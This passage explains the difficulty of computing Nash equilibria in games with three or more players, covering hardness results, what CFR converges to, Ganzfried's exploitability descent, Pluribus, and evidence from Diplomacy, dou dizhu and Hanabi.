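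Etessami and Yannakakis also showed that getting near an equilibrium is at least as hard as the *square-root sum problem*, which asks whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k for given whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. Even if a three-player game has only one equilibrium, and a certain action has a probability there of either 0 or nearly 1, a method that could tell which would also solve this problem. A calculator settles most cases, but nobody has proved that a manageable number of digits always suffices when the two sides are extremely close. Whether the problem belongs to NP has been open since the 1970s. A fast method for getting near an equilibrium would settle that question, but their result does not rule out such a method.

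| Result | What it rules out, if its assumption holds | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Daskalakis and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | a polynomial-time method that finds an equilibrium, or gets ε down to 1/n, in every game | fast methods for special kinds of game or for a fixed ε |
| Rubinstein | polynomial-time methods for every fixed ε with two players | a polynomial-time method at a larger ε, such as 0.31 |
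| Deng and colleagues | one fixed ε below 1 that works for any number of players | a separate guarantee for each number of players |
| Etessami and Yannakakis | a fast way to get near a true equilibrium with three or more players | a small ε without closeness; closeness with two players |

All four results concern games written as payoff tables. Game trees with hidden information include these games as a special case, so they are at least as hard. A solver may still do well on the game its user cares about, because none of the results is about any particular game.

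### What CFR converges to

Regret matching limits a player's regret whatever the other players do, so CFR still drives every player's average regret towards zero in games with three or more players. But outside two-player zero-sum games, this yields only a *coarse correlated equilibrium*.

Suppose a referee draws a joint plan, one strategy for each player, from a known probability distribution and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player could do better on average by deciding before the draw to ignore the referee and play one fixed strategy while the others follow their instructions. After a run of CFR, the referee can pick one of the past iterations at random and hand out its strategies. The most a player could gain by committing to a fixed strategy is then exactly that player's average regret, so if every average regret is at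 most ε, no player can gain more than ε.

This is a weak condition. Suppose the referee in rock-paper-scissors always gives both players the same move, choosing each move a third of the time. Every game is a tie. A player who instead commits to rock in advance meets rock, paper and scissors equally often and also breaks even, so the condition holds. But a player told to play rock can infer that the opponent will play rock too, and would do better with paper.

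In real play, no referee coordinates the copies of a program. Each copy draws its actions independently from its own average strategy, which can undo what the joint plan achieved. Suppose two drivers each earn 2 if both keep right, 1 if both keep left and 0 otherwise, and that both kept right in half the iterations and left in the other half. Each earned 1.5 on average, and always keeping right would have earned only 1, so neither has any regret. The average strategy for both is to keep right half the time. If they follow it independently, each earns 0.75 on average. Either could raise this to 1 by always keeping right, so ε is 0.25 even though the regret is below zero.

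### Descending on the gains themselves

Since low regret doesn't ensure a small ε, a solver can try to directly reduce what players gain by deviating. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this on three-player Kuhn poker, where each player receives one card from a deck whose size can vary. The best exact solver needed 1.1 seconds with four cards but did not finish within eight hours with five, although the five-card game has only 20 information sets per player.

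Each iteration of the method has three steps:

1. For each player, compute a best response to the other two and the gain from switching to it.
2. Add up the three gains and move all the strategies a small step in the direction that reduces the sum.
3. Replace the result with the nearest valid set of strategies, since a step can produce negative probabilities.

Ganzfried reports the largest of the three players' gains, which is the ε of an ε-Nash equilibrium, and calls it exploitability. This maximum depends on only one player's gain at any moment, so a descent step on it may reduce that gain while raising another. After 20,000 iterations on the five-card game, the largest gain was 0.0016 when descending on the sum of the gains, compared with 0.0236 when descending on the maximum.

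Plain CFR did extremely well on this game for several hundred iterations and then became significantly worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but fluctuated. The new method improved slowly and almost without interruption, and finished with a largest gain similar to that of fictitious play. But with six cards, both CFR and fictitious play stayed ahead of the new method throughout.

Combining methods gave the best results. Ganzfried ran fictitious play for 1,000 iterations, then descended on the sum, starting from the strategies with the smallest ε found. This brought ε well below 0.0001.

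The comparison used two very small games, started each method from the same uniform strategies, and left out faster variants such as CFR+ and discounted CFR. The descent can also get stuck, because the sum of the gains may have local minima that aren't equilibria. Still, when running CFR with three or more players, it makes sense to compute ε at intervals and keep the best strategies found, because the last ones may be worse. This is possible only in small games. Ganzfried's program needs every player's action sequences in memory, and even three-player Leduc hold'em is too large for that.

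### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, describes Pluribus, a program that had beaten top professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em by 2019. Pluribus computed a blueprint by running a sampling form of CFR on an abstraction of the game, which took 12,400 processor-core hours. During play it used the depth-limited search described earlier, in which each remaining player chose among four ways to continue.

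Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two experiments, using AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. In one, a single copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. It won 48 mbb/g with a standard error of 25, so a 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of the program, which could not communicate with each other. The two professionals lost 32 mbb/g on average, with a standard error of 15.

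The match against five copies is closer to a test of equilibrium, because only one player departs from the strategy. Two very strong players found no gain in 5,000 hands each, though a best response might still gain a lot. The match against five professionals tests how the program does when everyone else at the table plays differently, which ε does not measure.

Brown and Sandholm aimed for Pluribus to beat strong humans consistently, and did not present it as an approximate equilibrium. They acknowledged that their methods had no strong theoretical guarantees beyond two-player zero-sum games, and they doubted that a Nash equilibrium was the right goal with six players.

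This result could mean that the missing guarantee matters little. Gibson reported that CFR had already produced winning three-player programs, and Pluribus cost far less to train than the heads-up programs before it. On this view, someone who needs a strong player can do without the guarantee if self-play keeps producing strategies that beat the best humans.

Alternatively, poker may be an unusually favourable case. Most players fold early, so a typical hand soon becomes a two-player contest, and the rules forbid players to cooperate. Revan MacQueen and James Wright formalized this idea in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023). A *polymatrix* game is a sum of separate two-player games, one for each pair of players. They proved that if a game is close to a sum of two-player zero-sum games and meets a further stability condition, a strategy learned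 by self-play can lose only a limited amount when the other players change their strategies.

Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players depend on temporary alliances, is much further from that structure. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin, David Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown trained a program to play the version without messages, using only self-play. Its play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, which they took as strong evidence that the game has several equilibria. They concluded that self-play might not be enough to reach superhuman play in Diplomacy.

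More recent successes don't settle the question, because they avoid the problem of choosing between equilibria. Sokota and colleagues applied the methods behind Ataraxos to the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, in which one player, the landlord, competes against two cooperating peasants, and beat the strongest earlier programs. The game has only two opposing sides, and in the tests one program played both peasants, so the partners always had compatible strategies. Sokota and colleagues also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players who share a single score. The evidence fits the second reading better, because self-play has done well where players' interests are almost entirely opposed or entirely shared, and where any partners learned to play the same way as the program.
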